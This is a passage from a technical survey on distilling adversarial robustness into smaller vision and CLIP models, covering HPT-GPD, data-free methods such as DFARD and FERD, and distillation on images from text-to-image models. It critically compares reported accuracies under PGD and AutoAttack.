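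Under AutoAttack, however, the student loses two thirds of its robust accuracy. Fu and colleagues ran only AutoAttack's two PGD variants, so running all four attacks could only lower the result further. CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten everyday classes each, account for half of the remaining average. On the other 14 datasets, the student averages 6.4%. Its accuracy on pet breeds falls from 50.45% under PGD to 10.06% under AutoAttack, and on EuroSAT's satellite images from 25.69% to 0.12%.

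Adversarially fine-tuned models don't usually lose this much between the two tests. In the experiments by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA and PMG-AFT lost about two points each. But Wang and colleagues, whose PMG-AFT code Fu and colleagues built on, also saw large losses. Their TeCoA model fell from 26.96% to 10.33% and their PMG-AFT model from 31.95% to 17.91%. The PGD test in this code may be weak, which would also explain why the original CLIP scores 17.38% on it. Either way, 11.43% is the more reliable figure for HPT-GPD.

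The comparison with TeCoA is also doubtful. Fu and colleagues write that they trained and tested all baselines under the same settings, but their TeCoA results match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal on every dataset, so Fu and colleagues seem to have copied them. They also left TeCoA out of their comparison under AutoAttack, the stricter attack. Against the AutoAttack results from Wang and colleagues, HPT-GPD is only 1.1 points ahead of TeCoA and 6.5 points behind PMG-AFT. Figures from different papers can't settle the ranking, but HPT-GPD's advantage under AutoAttack is not established.

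Only PGD results are available at larger perturbation budgets. After training and testing at 4/255, HPT-GPD averaged 17.76% accuracy and TeCoA 7.89%, though the two tied on ImageNet at just under 4%. HPT-GPD had a larger lead on clean images, with 55.99% against 36.86%. After training and testing at 8/255, the PGD averages were 5.73% for HPT-GPD and 1.35% for TeCoA.

### Clean distillation, an ensemble and an adaptive attack

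Fu and colleagues also distilled the ViT-B/16 into the ViT-B/32 using only clean images. The student scored 11.72% under PGD, below the 17.38% they report for the original CLIP. An ordinary teacher thus passes on no robustness when the student never trains on adversarial examples. DAD students, also taught by an ordinary CLIP, scored zero under AutoAttack.

Another control combined the two ordinary CLIP models into an ensemble without any adversarial training. The ensemble reached only 18.07%, hardly more than the original ViT-B/32 alone. Proxy robustness, where each model resists attacks made on the other, does not protect against an attacker who can use both models' gradients to look for a perturbation that fools both.

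The adaptive attack used gradients from both the student and the teacher. The student scored 42.48% under this attack, and Fu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to it. But the score is seven points higher than under plain PGD, so the adaptive attack was weaker than the attack it was meant to improve on. The finished student works without its teacher, so fooling the teacher too only uses up part of the perturbation budget. A stricter adaptive attack would target the student alone, with more steps, several random starts and different losses, as AutoAttack partly does.

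### Other teachers, and a ResNet-50 student

Fu and colleagues tried one student whose image encoder was clearly smaller than its teacher's. The student was a ResNet-50 CLIP, and the teacher was a ViT-B/32. They report that the student beat TeCoA on most datasets, both on clean images and under PGD, but they give the results only as a chart and don't test this student with AutoAttack.

ALIGN is a useful teacher for testing the main idea, because adversarial examples made against CLIP hardly affect it. The table gives accuracies in per cent on three of the test sets. The last three rows show ViT-B/32 models under PGD.

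| Model and test | Flowers102 | Caltech256 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN, clean images | 52.48 | 81.96 | 44.57 |
| ALIGN, examples made against CLIP | 51.24 | 80.65 | 43.64 |
| Student of ALIGN, attacked | 21.00 | 41.14 | 8.66 |
| Student of CLIP ViT-B/16, attacked | 28.04 | 50.06 | 14.90 |
| TeCoA, no teacher, attacked | 23.05 | 40.56 | 12.69 |

The student trained with ALIGN is less robust than the TeCoA model on flowers and cars and only slightly more robust on Caltech256, so strong proxy robustness is not enough to make a good teacher. These weak results are probably largely due to ALIGN classifying only 31.93% of the clean Tiny-ImageNet training images correctly, which gives the student many wrong targets. Fu and colleagues recommend prioritizing a teacher's clean accuracy over how much its architecture differs from the student's.

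Fu and colleagues then compared the ordinary ViT-B/16 teacher with one they had adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, using direct transfer to a ViT-B/32. The robust teacher raised the student's accuracy under PGD on Tiny-ImageNet from 31.30% to 51.88%, but lowered its average on nine other datasets from 43.2% to 25.6%. They conclude against adversarially fine-tuning the teacher on the training dataset beforehand.

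The student of the robust teacher averaged only 30.6% on clean images from those nine datasets, so it kept more than four fifths of that accuracy under attack. It classified unfamiliar images poorly even without an attack, most likely because fine-tuning on the small Tiny-ImageNet had damaged its teacher. The TeCoA teacher used for MOO-AD still had 70.77% clean accuracy outside ImageNet, and its students became more robust on those datasets too. The result is a good reason to avoid narrowly fine-tuned teachers, but not robust teachers in general. De Palma found the opposite ranking with conventional classifiers, where a robust teacher raised certified accuracy and an ordinary one lowered it.

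### Adversarial prompt distillation

An ordinary CLIP model can also teach a student whose original weights stay fixed while only its prompts, which are extra input vectors, are trained. For text, learned vectors replace words such as "a photo of a". For images, they are placed alongside the vectors that represent patches of the picture. Adversarial prompt tuning trains these prompts on adversarial examples. Earlier methods mostly used prompts for either text or images, while adversarial prompt distillation, from 2024, uses them for both and adds a CLIP teacher that was not adversarially trained.

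The teacher receives clean images and the student perturbed ones, so the teacher doesn't need any proxy robustness. The teacher's prompts are still trained during distillation, which adapts its predictions to the task. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy than with earlier prompt tuning, and presents this as evidence that a non-robust teacher can improve a student's robustness. But the student still trains on adversarial examples, and the adapted teacher has learned more about the task than an untouched CLIP. A fair control would train the same prompts on both sides with the true labels and no teacher.

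Wang and colleagues provide a partial control of this kind by testing both TeCoA and PMG-AFT with learned image prompts. Averaged over their 16 datasets, TeCoA's prompts gave 18.27% accuracy under PGD and 28.50% on clean images. PMG-AFT's prompts, which were also trained with guidance from the original CLIP, gave 22.74% and 36.03%. Guidance improved both accuracies, but full fine-tuning with PMG-AFT did far better than either set of prompts. Prompts save memory and storage for each new task, but they don't shrink the model that processes the image.

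### Does the robustness come from the teacher?

ARD students became robust even with ordinary, non-robust teachers, because they trained on perturbed images. Fu and colleagues cite ARD as showing that non-robust teachers produce non-robust students, but that claim applies to distillation on clean images.

Experiments with CLIP support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues added guidance from the original CLIP to TeCoA, accuracy under PGD rose by only 1.5 points. Training the student to also match its own predictions on clean images added another 3.6 points. Xing and colleagues measured AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack at 34.94% without guidance. It rose to 37.74% when they added losses comparing the student's outputs and image vectors with those of the original CLIP and with the student's own on clean images.

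In FARE, an ordinary CLIP supplies all the targets. The clean image is within the perturbation budget, so a low loss also keeps the new encoder's vectors for clean images close to the original CLIP's. As Schlarmann and colleagues point out, larger systems can then use the new encoder without retraining. ARD and FARE both show that a teacher doesn't need adversarial training if it labels clean images and the student trains on perturbed ones.

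HPT-GPD's distinctive claim is that an ordinary teacher can also label the perturbed images, but its ablations don't isolate the benefit of those labels. The baseline, PMG-AFT, already learns from an ordinary CLIP, and no version is trained with the warm-up loss alone. The main phase also uses a much higher learning rate than Wang and colleagues used for PMG-AFT, and Fu and colleagues found this high rate crucial. Running the same schedule and weight averaging with true labels, and again with the teacher's predictions on clean images, would show how much proxy robustness contributes.

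These studies provide little evidence about small models. In the main experiment, the ViT-B/16 teacher has about 86 million parameters in its image encoder, and the ViT-B/32 student has about 88 million. The teacher needs more computation because it divides each picture into smaller patches. Both start as fully pretrained CLIP models, so the student can already classify unfamiliar images and mainly has to keep that ability while becoming more robust. The ResNet-50 is smaller, but it also starts as a pretrained CLIP. A MobileNet without such pretraining would have to learn both abilities at once, and none of these studies tried to teach it both with an ordinary CLIP.

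## Distilling adversarial robustness without the training data

MOO-AD, MMT-ARD and HPT-GPD train their students on public image collections, but someone who wants to shrink a robust face recognizer or X-ray classifier may have the trained model without the images it was trained on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists privacy, transmission problems and legal limits as the usual reasons. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Facebook's DeepFace, which was trained on four million confidential face images. Data-free distillation replaces the missing images with synthetic ones derived from the teacher. The robust teachers in this work are all conventional classifiers, not CLIP models, and were adversarially trained on images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels (28 by 28 in the oldest datasets).

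### Data impressions

Nayak and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to test whether students distilled without data are robust. Their method recovers images from the teacher one at a time. It treats the weights w_k that lead to class k in the teacher's last layer as a template for that class, and measures how similar two classes are by the cosine of their templates:

C(i, j) = (w_i · w_j) / (‖w_i‖ · ‖w_j‖)

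For each class, these similarities set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to one. A list drawn for "cat" tends to give dogs more probability than trucks. The method then starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the teacher's prediction matches the list. The resulting images, called data impressions, mostly look nothing like real photographs. The student learns to match the teacher's soft labels on these images, without training on any adversarial examples.

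The table shows how much of their robust teachers' accuracy three students kept, in per cent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes.

| Dataset | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.01 | 95.00 | 95.85 | 54.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.15 | 73.41 | 68.44 | 39.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99 | 46.53 | 54.38 | 24.92 |

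Nayak and colleagues write that data impressions "consistently uphold the robustness properties" of the teachers, but the students lost between 43% and 46% of their teachers' accuracy under attack. The students did inherit some robustness, since a CIFAR-10 student of an ordinary teacher scored only 15.24% under PGD. Nayak and colleagues suggest that a robust teacher yields images resembling perturbed training data. However, Goldblum and colleagues found that distilling a robust teacher on real, unperturbed images can be enough to make a student robust. Nayak and colleagues didn't try this with the same teacher, so the robustness may come from the soft labels rather than the images.

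### Training a generator from the teacher

Later methods mostly train a generator G, a network that turns random noise z and a class y into an image x̂ = G(z, y). The teacher stays fixed, but its gradients show the generator how to change its images. A typical loss for the generator has three parts:

L_G = CE(T(x̂), y) + λ_bn · Σ over layers l of (‖μ_l(x̂) − μ_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x̂) − σ²_l‖) − λ_adv · KL(T(x̂), S(x̂))

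The first part pushes the generator toward images that the teacher assigns to class y. The second uses information about the original data that the teacher retains. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the mean μ_l and variance σ²_l of their inputs during training, and this part pushes the generator toward images with similar statistics. The third part favors images on which student and teacher disagree, much as ConfiG does with its edited photographs.

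Training alternates between the generator and the student. After some updates to the generator, PGD perturbs its images x̂ into x̂′, and the student trains on both, for example with the loss from RSLAD. This loss suits synthetic images because it doesn't use labels. An image generated as a cat may be a texture that only the teacher classifies as one, so the intended class is a poor target. *DataFreeShield*, which makes an existing non-robust classifier robust without data, drops the labels for the same reason.

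The terms of the generator's loss conflict. The class loss favors images that show a class very clearly, but the student and teacher agree on those images, so the student soon learns nothing more from a generator that makes only those. In one experiment, multiplying the weight of the class loss by five lowered the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.73% to 33.67%.

### DFARD: an adaptive temperature and generator

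*Model Robustness Meets Data Privacy* (2023), published the following year as *Out of Thin Air*, defined data-free adversarial robustness distillation (DFARD) as a separate task and used the same name for its method. The paper argues that the task is hard because the upper bound on the information the student can receive is lower than with real data.

A standard result, the data-processing inequality, gives one way to see why. Let D be the original dataset, T the teacher trained on it and S the student. If everything the student receives comes from the teacher and random noise, then

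I(D; S) ≤ I(D; T)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The student can't learn anything about the dataset that training the teacher has already discarded. With the real images at hand, it could.

Data-free distillation can work despite the bound, because the student only has to imitate the teacher, and the teacher can label any image. The difficulty is finding useful images. A 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour channels has 3,072 values, and nearly every combination of them is noise, for which the teacher's label isn't useful.

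DFARD therefore tries to get more out of each synthetic image. Its interactive temperature changes as the teacher and student interact during training, whereas ordinary distillation uses a fixed temperature. The most useful temperature may differ between an untrained student and one that nearly matches the teacher. The adaptive generator likewise adjusts the weights of the losses in L_G during training. This also avoids a search over fixed weights, which would be awkward without real images on which to compare the results. DataFreeShield instead draws the weights at random for every batch, so that different batches contain different kinds of images.

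### How much robustness the students keep

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the most useful comparison of these methods in *FERD*, for which they retrained seven earlier methods with the same teachers. On CIFAR-10, the teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 and the students were ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and "worst" is the student's AutoAttack accuracy on its worst class. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, which is presumably the usual 8/255. Fast is a data-free distillation method from 2022 to which Li and colleagues added PGD examples and the RSLAD loss. They don't list the teacher's accuracy on its worst class.

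| Model | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (teacher) | 86.55 | 61.53 | 57.30 | not listed |
| ResNet-18, Fast with RSLAD | 72.20 | 39.64 | 33.24 | 17.70 |
| ResNet-18, DFARD | 67.93 | 37.34 | 34.48 | 12.00 |
| ResNet-18, DERD | 73.91 | 30.55 | 28.61 | 11.80 |
| ResNet-18, DFHL | 74.42 | 36.99 | 36.39 | 18.50 |
| ResNet-18, FERD | 79.26 | 42.24 | 40.12 | 20.80 |
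| MobileNetV2, Fast with RSLAD | 58.60 | 24.28 | 18.35 | 6.80 |
| MobileNetV2, DFARD | 66.32 | 33.84 | 31.81 | 8.10 |
| MobileNetV2, DERD | 69.80 | 28.82 | 25.80 | 12.00 |
| MobileNetV2, DFHL | 70.83 | 33.27 | 32.58 | 13.70 |
| MobileNetV2, FERD | 78.34 | 41.63 | 38.06 | 20.30 |

DFARD's students keep 60% and 56% of the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. FERD, the newest method, raises these figures to 70% and 66%. DFARD is little better than Fast for the ResNet-18 but much better for the smaller MobileNetV2.

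Neither the DFARD nor the FERD paper trains the same students from the same teacher on real images, so the robustness lost by distilling without the data has to be estimated from other studies. Zi and colleagues' RSLAD students, trained on the real CIFAR-10, kept 97% and 95% of their teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models* (2023) reports 54.23% for a ResNet-18 distilled on real data. Even without a separate teacher, TRADES made Zi and colleagues' two networks about nine points more robust than FERD makes the same architectures. These results come from different papers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that anyone with access to the data should train on it, with or without a robust teacher.

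Every method does badly on harder datasets. The CIFAR-100 teacher scores 31.15% under AutoAttack, and its ResNet-18 students score 20.21% with DFARD and 21.79% with FERD. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the teacher scores 18.56%, and the students score 10.84% with DFARD and 11.24% with FERD.

Some of the students' robustness again comes without adversarial training. When Li and colleagues used Fast in its original form, which trains only on unperturbed synthetic images, the ResNet-18 still reached 27.95% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial examples and the RSLAD loss raised this by 5.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points. The gain in robustness depends on the method that generates the images. For the MobileNetV2, the same additions raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.87% to 18.09% with CMI, another data-free method, but only from 14.59% to 18.35% with Fast.

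### DERD and DFHL

*DERD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the student two teachers, one expert in clean images and one in perturbed images, and uses the same synthetic data for both. The clean and perturbed tasks each produce a gradient, and when these point in opposite directions, one update partly undoes the other. A stochastic gradient aggregation module combines the two gradients to balance clean accuracy against robustness.

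In the CIFAR-10 comparison, DERD's ResNet-18 is six points more accurate than DFARD's on clean images but six points less accurate under AutoAttack. B-MTARD showed a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness with real images. On CIFAR-100, DERD's ResNet-18 beats DFARD's by 3.6 points on clean images and 0.8 under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues don't say which clean teacher they used to retrain DERD, and a poor choice could explain part of its weak result on CIFAR-10.

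*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) introduces DFHL, which approaches the problem as theft. The thief can send images to someone else's robust classifier but sees only the class it chooses, without probabilities. To learn more from each answer, DFHL sends images near the boundaries between classes. It finds them by repeatedly changing a synthetic image x in the direction that makes the copy M less certain:

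x ← x + η · sign(∇ H(M(x)))

H is again the entropy of the prediction. DFHL sets no limit on how far the image may move. In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, the copy reached 77.86% accuracy on clean images and 39.51% under AutoAttack, 4.71 and 8.40 points below the original. Soft labels therefore help transfer robustness but are not essential, and hiding the probabilities gives the owner of a robust model limited protection.

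That copy learned from a classifier with 47.91% accuracy under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' DFHL student had a teacher nine points more robust, but was slightly less robust than the copy, at 36.39%. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but a second result also suggests that the teacher isn't what limits these students. When Li and colleagues switched to a larger teacher, WideResNet-34-20, FERD's ResNet-18 student fell from 40.12% to 38.67%, while the DFARD and DFHL students stayed within 0.2 points of their earlier scores. They don't report how robust the larger teacher is. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Lee and Chung list is much more robust, at 73.71%, but their experiments with real data give little reason to expect a large gain from using it as a teacher.

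### FERD: unequal robustness across classes

A student can have almost no robustness on some classes even when its average robustness is much higher. DFARD's ResNet-18 resists AutoAttack on 34.48% of all CIFAR-10 test images but on only 12.00% of those in its worst class. Li and colleagues found that students tend to be weak on the same classes as their teacher, and that distillation widens the differences between classes even if the generator makes the same number of images for each. Attacked images of a given class are also misclassified as some classes far more often than as others.

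FERD, short for fairness-enhanced data-free adversarial robustness distillation, first changes how many images of each class the generator makes. It perturbs the synthetic images with PGD and computes the teacher's margin on each perturbed image x̂′,

m = T(x̂′)_y − max over j ≠ y of T(x̂′)_j

which is negative when the attack succeeds. If D_c is the average of −m for class c, the generator draws that class with probability

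p_c = exp(D_c) / Σ_k exp(D_k)

On CIFAR-10, the weakest class received a weight of 0.314, about three times its equal share of 0.1.

The second change is to the content of the images. FERD adds noise to the channels of one of the teacher's inner layers and learns how much noise each channel tolerates before the teacher misclassifies the image. It treats channels that tolerate little noise as non-robust. The generator is then trained to make images for which these channels, taken alone, favour no class, so that an attack cannot easily push the prediction toward a particular class.

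Third, FERD changes the attack used in training. It looks for a perturbed image x̂′ that maximizes

KL(T(x̂), T(x̂′)) − 0.5 · KL(U, T(x̂′))

where U gives every class the same probability. The first term moves the teacher's prediction away from the one on the unperturbed image, and the second keeps it from settling on a single wrong class. The attack is on the teacher, as in DAD, whereas ARD and RSLAD attack the student. The student matches the teacher's prediction on x̂ for both versions of the image, with five times as much weight on the unperturbed one.

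Li and colleagues offer a proof that training against evenly spread targets also protects against ordinary attacks. The proof concerns attacks that each aim at one wrong class drawn at random, and bounds the ordinary risk by the number of wrong classes times the average risk over those attacks:

R_ordinary ≤ (C − 1) · R_even

With ten classes, an average risk of 0.1 would still allow an ordinary risk of 0.9. FERD's own examples also differ in that they pull each prediction towards a mixture of all classes instead of towards a single one.

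FERD has the best worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10. It beats DFHL, the runner-up under AutoAttack, by 2.3 points with ResNet-18 and 6.6 with MobileNetV2. It also has the lowest normalized standard deviation, which is the spread of accuracy across classes divided by the average. For ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, this is 0.325, compared with 0.351 for DFHL. Multiplying each value by its average gives the spread, which is 13.0 points for FERD and 12.8 for DFHL. For MobileNetV2, the spread is 13.3 points for FERD and 12.0 for DFHL. FERD's students are more robust overall than DFHL's, but by this measure their accuracy is no more even across classes. DFARD, with a spread of 19 points, is clearly less even than both.

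The ablations give better evidence that the reweighting works. Without it, the ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy fell from 20.80% to 17.20%, while its average rose by 0.3 points. Removing the other two changes together lowered the average by 1.3 points and worst-class accuracy by 0.5. The table labels these results AutoAttack, but the full method's average of 42.24% is its PGD result in the main comparison, so the table may mix the two attacks. Even without the other two changes, the average was 40.92%, above every earlier method under PGD. Most of FERD's lead in average robustness must therefore come from its generator and training settings rather than from the parts meant to improve fairness. Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack depended heavily on one of those settings, the loss weights, ranging from 11.80% to 20.80% across the values Li and colleagues tried. They mention no separate validation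 images for choosing among these values.

On datasets with more classes, the weakest classes still have almost no robustness. On the worst tenth of CIFAR-100 classes, FERD's ResNet-18 averages 1.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and its MobileNetV2 averages 2.30%. On Tiny-ImageNet, every method scores zero by the same measure.

The published numbers also differ from those in the 2025 preprint of *FERD*, which gave the ResNet-18 55.10% under PGD instead of 42.24%. The earlier methods' PGD scores fell by similar amounts, but their clean accuracies did not change and their AutoAttack results barely did, so the preprint evidently used a much weaker PGD test. The gain in worst-class accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, fell from 15.1 points in the preprint's abstract to 11.3 in the published version.

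### What a robust CLIP teacher would require

No published study seems to have applied this method to an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. The nearest work, *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024), uses an ordinary CLIP teacher and real images from each task. One reason may be that few people need the method, since TeCoA and FARE fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, which is public, and a pretrained text-to-image model can generate images of almost anything else. It would be more useful for a CLIP model fine-tuned on private images, such as a hospital's X-rays.

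The class loss would have to change first, because CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One could choose a list, but the student would then learn only to tell those classes apart. A more general version would draw a text t from a large collection and train the generator to make an image whose vector matches it:

L_text = 1 − cos(φ_T(x̂), ψ(t))

The student could then copy the teacher's image vectors instead of class probabilities, as CLIP-KD students partly do. Data impressions would carry over quite easily, since CLIP's text vectors can replace the class templates from the last layer. The main worry would be coverage, because a CLIP student should handle thousands of objects and several styles, and current generators already fail to protect the weakest ten of a hundred classes.

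The loss on stored statistics couldn't be used with most CLIP teachers, because vision transformers use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image and stores none. Nayak and colleagues point out that methods relying on batch normalization can't work on networks without it. CLIP's ResNet versions do have batch normalization, but the robust teachers for MOO-AD and MMT-ARD are both ViT-L/14. Without this loss, the generator would need some other guide to what natural images look like. Otherwise, images generated to fit only the teacher's outputs could differ greatly from any the student will be given.

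Larger images and models add to the difficulty. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images. FERD's training is already long for small images. It updates the student 88,000 times with 256 images each, equivalent to about 450 passes over CIFAR-10's training set, and updates the generator 44,000 times. MOO-AD, which has real images, needs ten passes over ImageNet. Every generator update and every step of FERD's attack would also need gradients through a ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has roughly six times as many parameters as the WideResNet.

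## Distilling on images from text-to-image models

A generator that learns only from a robust classifier must learn from scratch what natural images look like. Text-to-image models have already learned this from large image collections, and users can control what they generate with text prompts. These models can supply training images when a task has no real ones, or fill gaps in a set of real images.

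Most of this work aims at robustness to distribution shift. Prompt diversification and zero-shot distillation generate images from class names, while ConfiG edits real photographs. All three use teachers that handle unfamiliar kinds of images but have no special resistance to adversarial attacks. CaDistill, which uses a diffusion model as the teacher, tests robustness to both distribution shift and adversarial attacks. Placing a diffusion model in front of CLIP at test time defends only against adversarial attacks.

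### Prompt diversification

Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Vision-Language Foundation Models*, distilled CLIP ViT-B/32 into small ResNets from nothing but a list of class names. They made the images with VQGAN-CLIP, an older text-to-image method that doesn't use diffusion. A VQGAN decoder G turns a grid of vectors z into an image, and the method repeatedly adjusts z to minimise

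D(φ(G(z)), ψ(t))

where φ and ψ are CLIP's image and text encoders, t is the prompt, and D is a squared distance that grows with the angle between the two vectors. CLIP therefore guides the drawing and later teaches the student. For each finished image x̂, the student learns to predict its distance from the text of every one of the M classes:

y = [D(φ(x̂), ψ(t₁)), …, D(φ(x̂), ψ(t_M))]

L = ‖S(x̂) − y‖₁

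The loss is the sum of the absolute errors. If an image meant to show a horse looks partly like a dog, the target reflects this, which a plain label would not.

The main difficulty is getting varied images, because VQGAN-CLIP keeps producing much the same picture when given only the class name. Xuan and colleagues therefore varied the style part of the prompt in three ways.

Mix-Prompt uses 86 style words collected from the internet. It puts two of them into prompts for the same class and blends the resulting text vectors, λ · T₁ + (1 − λ) · T₂, with a random λ between 0 and 1. Random-Prompt needs no word list. CLIP's text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each word or word fragment, and Random-Prompt invents such a vector for a style that has no name. It draws each component d as

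v_d = μ_d + 10 · σ_d · ε_d

where μ_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation of that component over CLIP's whole vocabulary, and ε_d is standard normal noise. The factor 10 pushes most of these invented words far outside the range of real ones.

Contrastive-Prompt starts from such a random vector and then trains it to give a prompt unlike the earlier ones, which it keeps in a memory bank:

L_v = −log [ exp(cos(T, T⁺)/τ) / Σ_b exp(cos(T, T_b)/τ) ]

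T is the text vector of the new prompt, and each T_b is the text vector of another prompt. T⁺ comes from the new prompt with the letters of "in the style of" shuffled, which hardly changes its meaning.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over five runs of a ResNet-18 student trained on 3,000 images per class. The training images included no real pictures from these datasets. ImageCLEF combines photographs from three collections, and VisDA contains computer renderings and photographs of the same twelve classes.

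| Model or prompts | PACS, all | PACS, sketches | VLCS | ImageCLEF | VisDA, renderings | VisDA, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP teacher | 94.15 | 84.14 | 75.25 | 90.06 | 85.71 | 82.12 |
| Class name only | 52.81 | 25.27 | 57.90 | 73.10 | 69.99 | 65.58 |
| Mix-Prompt | 72.70 | 50.10 | 70.63 | 77.31 | 69.85 | 69.24 |
| Random-Prompt | 69.00 | 38.18 | 71.49 | 78.56 | 68.85 | 67.56 |
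| Contrastive-Prompt | 76.59 | 52.78 | 74.33 | 80.42 | 70.08 | 70.48 |

Contrastive-Prompt gains almost 24 points on PACS, mostly on images that aren't photographs. Accuracy rises from 48.57% to 80.42% on cartoons and by seven points on photographs, where it was already 86.18%. But the student is still 31 points behind CLIP on sketches.

A few style words are enough for most of this gain. With ten words, Mix-Prompt reached 71.21% on PACS, compared with 72.70% for all 86, and most of the difference came from sketches. A word list from the internet may also contain "cartoon" or "sketch", and those domains are then unseen only in that the student has no real examples of them. Random-Prompt avoids this objection but is clearly worse than Mix-Prompt on sketches.

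Varied prompts made no difference to average accuracy on VisDA's renderings. With Contrastive-Prompt, the ResNet-18 improved on people (from 65.25% to 78.80%) but got worse on skateboards (from 39.41% to 26.69%) and trains. Perhaps the added styles rarely resembled plain 3D models.

A ResNet-50 student reached 78.31% on PACS, so a larger network helps only a little. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real pictures from PACS's other domains, and it reached 85.7% without a teacher and 89.4% with RISE. Their network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, but the gap suggests that real pictures, even in a different style from the test pictures, are more useful for training than these synthetic ones.

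Xuan and colleagues also compared their method with older data-free methods, using a ResNet-50 version of CLIP as the teacher because those methods rely on stored batch normalization statistics. On PACS, Contrastive-Prompt reached 68.81%, compared with 55.13% for DeepInversion, the best of the older methods, and 28.43% for DFAD, which trains a generator from scratch. Adding the loss on stored statistics lowered Contrastive-Prompt's score to 62.16%, apparently because the statistics pulled the images towards typical web pictures, which often contain writing. A pretrained image generator therefore seems to be a better guide to natural images than a CLIP teacher's own statistics.

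### Zero-shot distillation and the choice of loss

In *Zero-Shot Distillation for Image Encoders*, Popp, Metzen and Hein (2024) generated their images with Stable Diffusion XL and found that the loss mattered more than the prompts. Their student replaces only CLIP's image encoder. A device that sorts images into a fixed list of classes doesn't need the text encoder, because it can use class vectors computed beforehand.

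The teacher was a ViT-B/32 with 86 million parameters in its image encoder, and the main student was a TinyViT with 11 million. In the first stage of training, the student learned from the teacher in a single pass over about 110 million real web images from DataComp. In the second, it made 96 passes over synthetic images of the classes it would have to recognize. Neither stage used real images from the target task.

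For each pet breed, flower, car or dish, Popp and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to generate options in categories such as place, time of day and camera angle. Fifteen options in each of four categories would give 50,625 combinations per class, so they used a technique from software testing to select 265 that still covered the options systematically.

They compared two main losses. The feature loss is the distance between the student's image vector s(x) and the teacher's φ(x), both scaled to length one:

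L = Σ over images of ‖s(x) − φ(x)‖₂

It uses no text or labels. The CLIP loss is CLIP's usual contrastive loss, with a caption that names the picture's class. The table gives accuracies in per cent on real test photographs.

| Model and training | Image encoder | Pets | Flowers | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 86M | 89.7 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 |
| Largest TinyCLIP tested | 61M | 87.3 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 73.4 |
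| TinyViT, web images only | 11M | 71.4 | 39.9 | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| then synthetic images, CLIP loss | 11M | 66.7 | 39.1 | 64.2 | 28.0 |
| then synthetic images, feature loss | 11M | 87.5 | 68.3 | 81.9 | 71.9 |
| then real task images, CLIP loss | 11M | 88.0 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| then real task images, feature loss | 11M | 88.7 | 68.4 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

With the feature loss, synthetic pictures were almost as useful as real ones for pets, flowers and cars, and brought the student within five points of a teacher nearly eight times its size. On food, the student was 11 points behind the teacher. Synthetic pictures also helped more than extra training on the web images, where five passes instead of one brought the student to only 78.4% on pets and 58.7% on cars.

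The CLIP loss worked very well on real task images but badly on synthetic ones, where it lowered three of the four accuracies. The student trained with it on synthetic images scored 97.9% on new synthetic pets, compared with 94.5% for the student trained with the feature loss. The CLIP-loss student had therefore learned to identify breeds in generated images in a way that did not carry over to photographs.

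To test this explanation, Popp and colleagues added a shortcut to the training data by generating each breed against a plain background of its own colour. They then tested the student on ordinary photographs, where it scored 24.3% with the CLIP loss and 84.4% with the feature loss. If every Persian cat sits on red, a student can satisfy the CLIP loss by detecting red, because all Persians have the same target text. The feature loss uses a different target for each picture, the teacher's vector, which varies with the cat's pose and coat. A student that detected only the background colour could not reproduce that variation.

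The CLIP loss differs from the feature loss not only in being contrastive but also in ignoring the teacher's image vectors. Popp and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss between the student's and the teacher's image vectors. After training on synthetic images, it gave 80.5% on pets, 57.7% on flowers, 79.3% on cars and 68.8% on food, which is 3 to 11 points below the feature loss but 14 to 41 above the CLIP loss. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from using the class text as the only target, and less of it from contrasting examples with one another.

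Combining losses can bring the harm back. In the test with coloured backgrounds, the feature loss still gave 81.2% when combined with the CLIP loss, but only 35.6% when combined with another label-based contrastive loss.

With the feature loss, replacing varied prompts with "a photo of a …" lowered accuracy on pets by only 1.6 points, compared with 26 points with the CLIP loss. The 1.6-point drop is much smaller than the effect on PACS, where varied prompts raised accuracy by up to 24 points. But the TinyViT had already been trained on 110 million real images before it was trained on synthetic ones, and it only had to recognize pets in photographs, not in cartoons and sketches.

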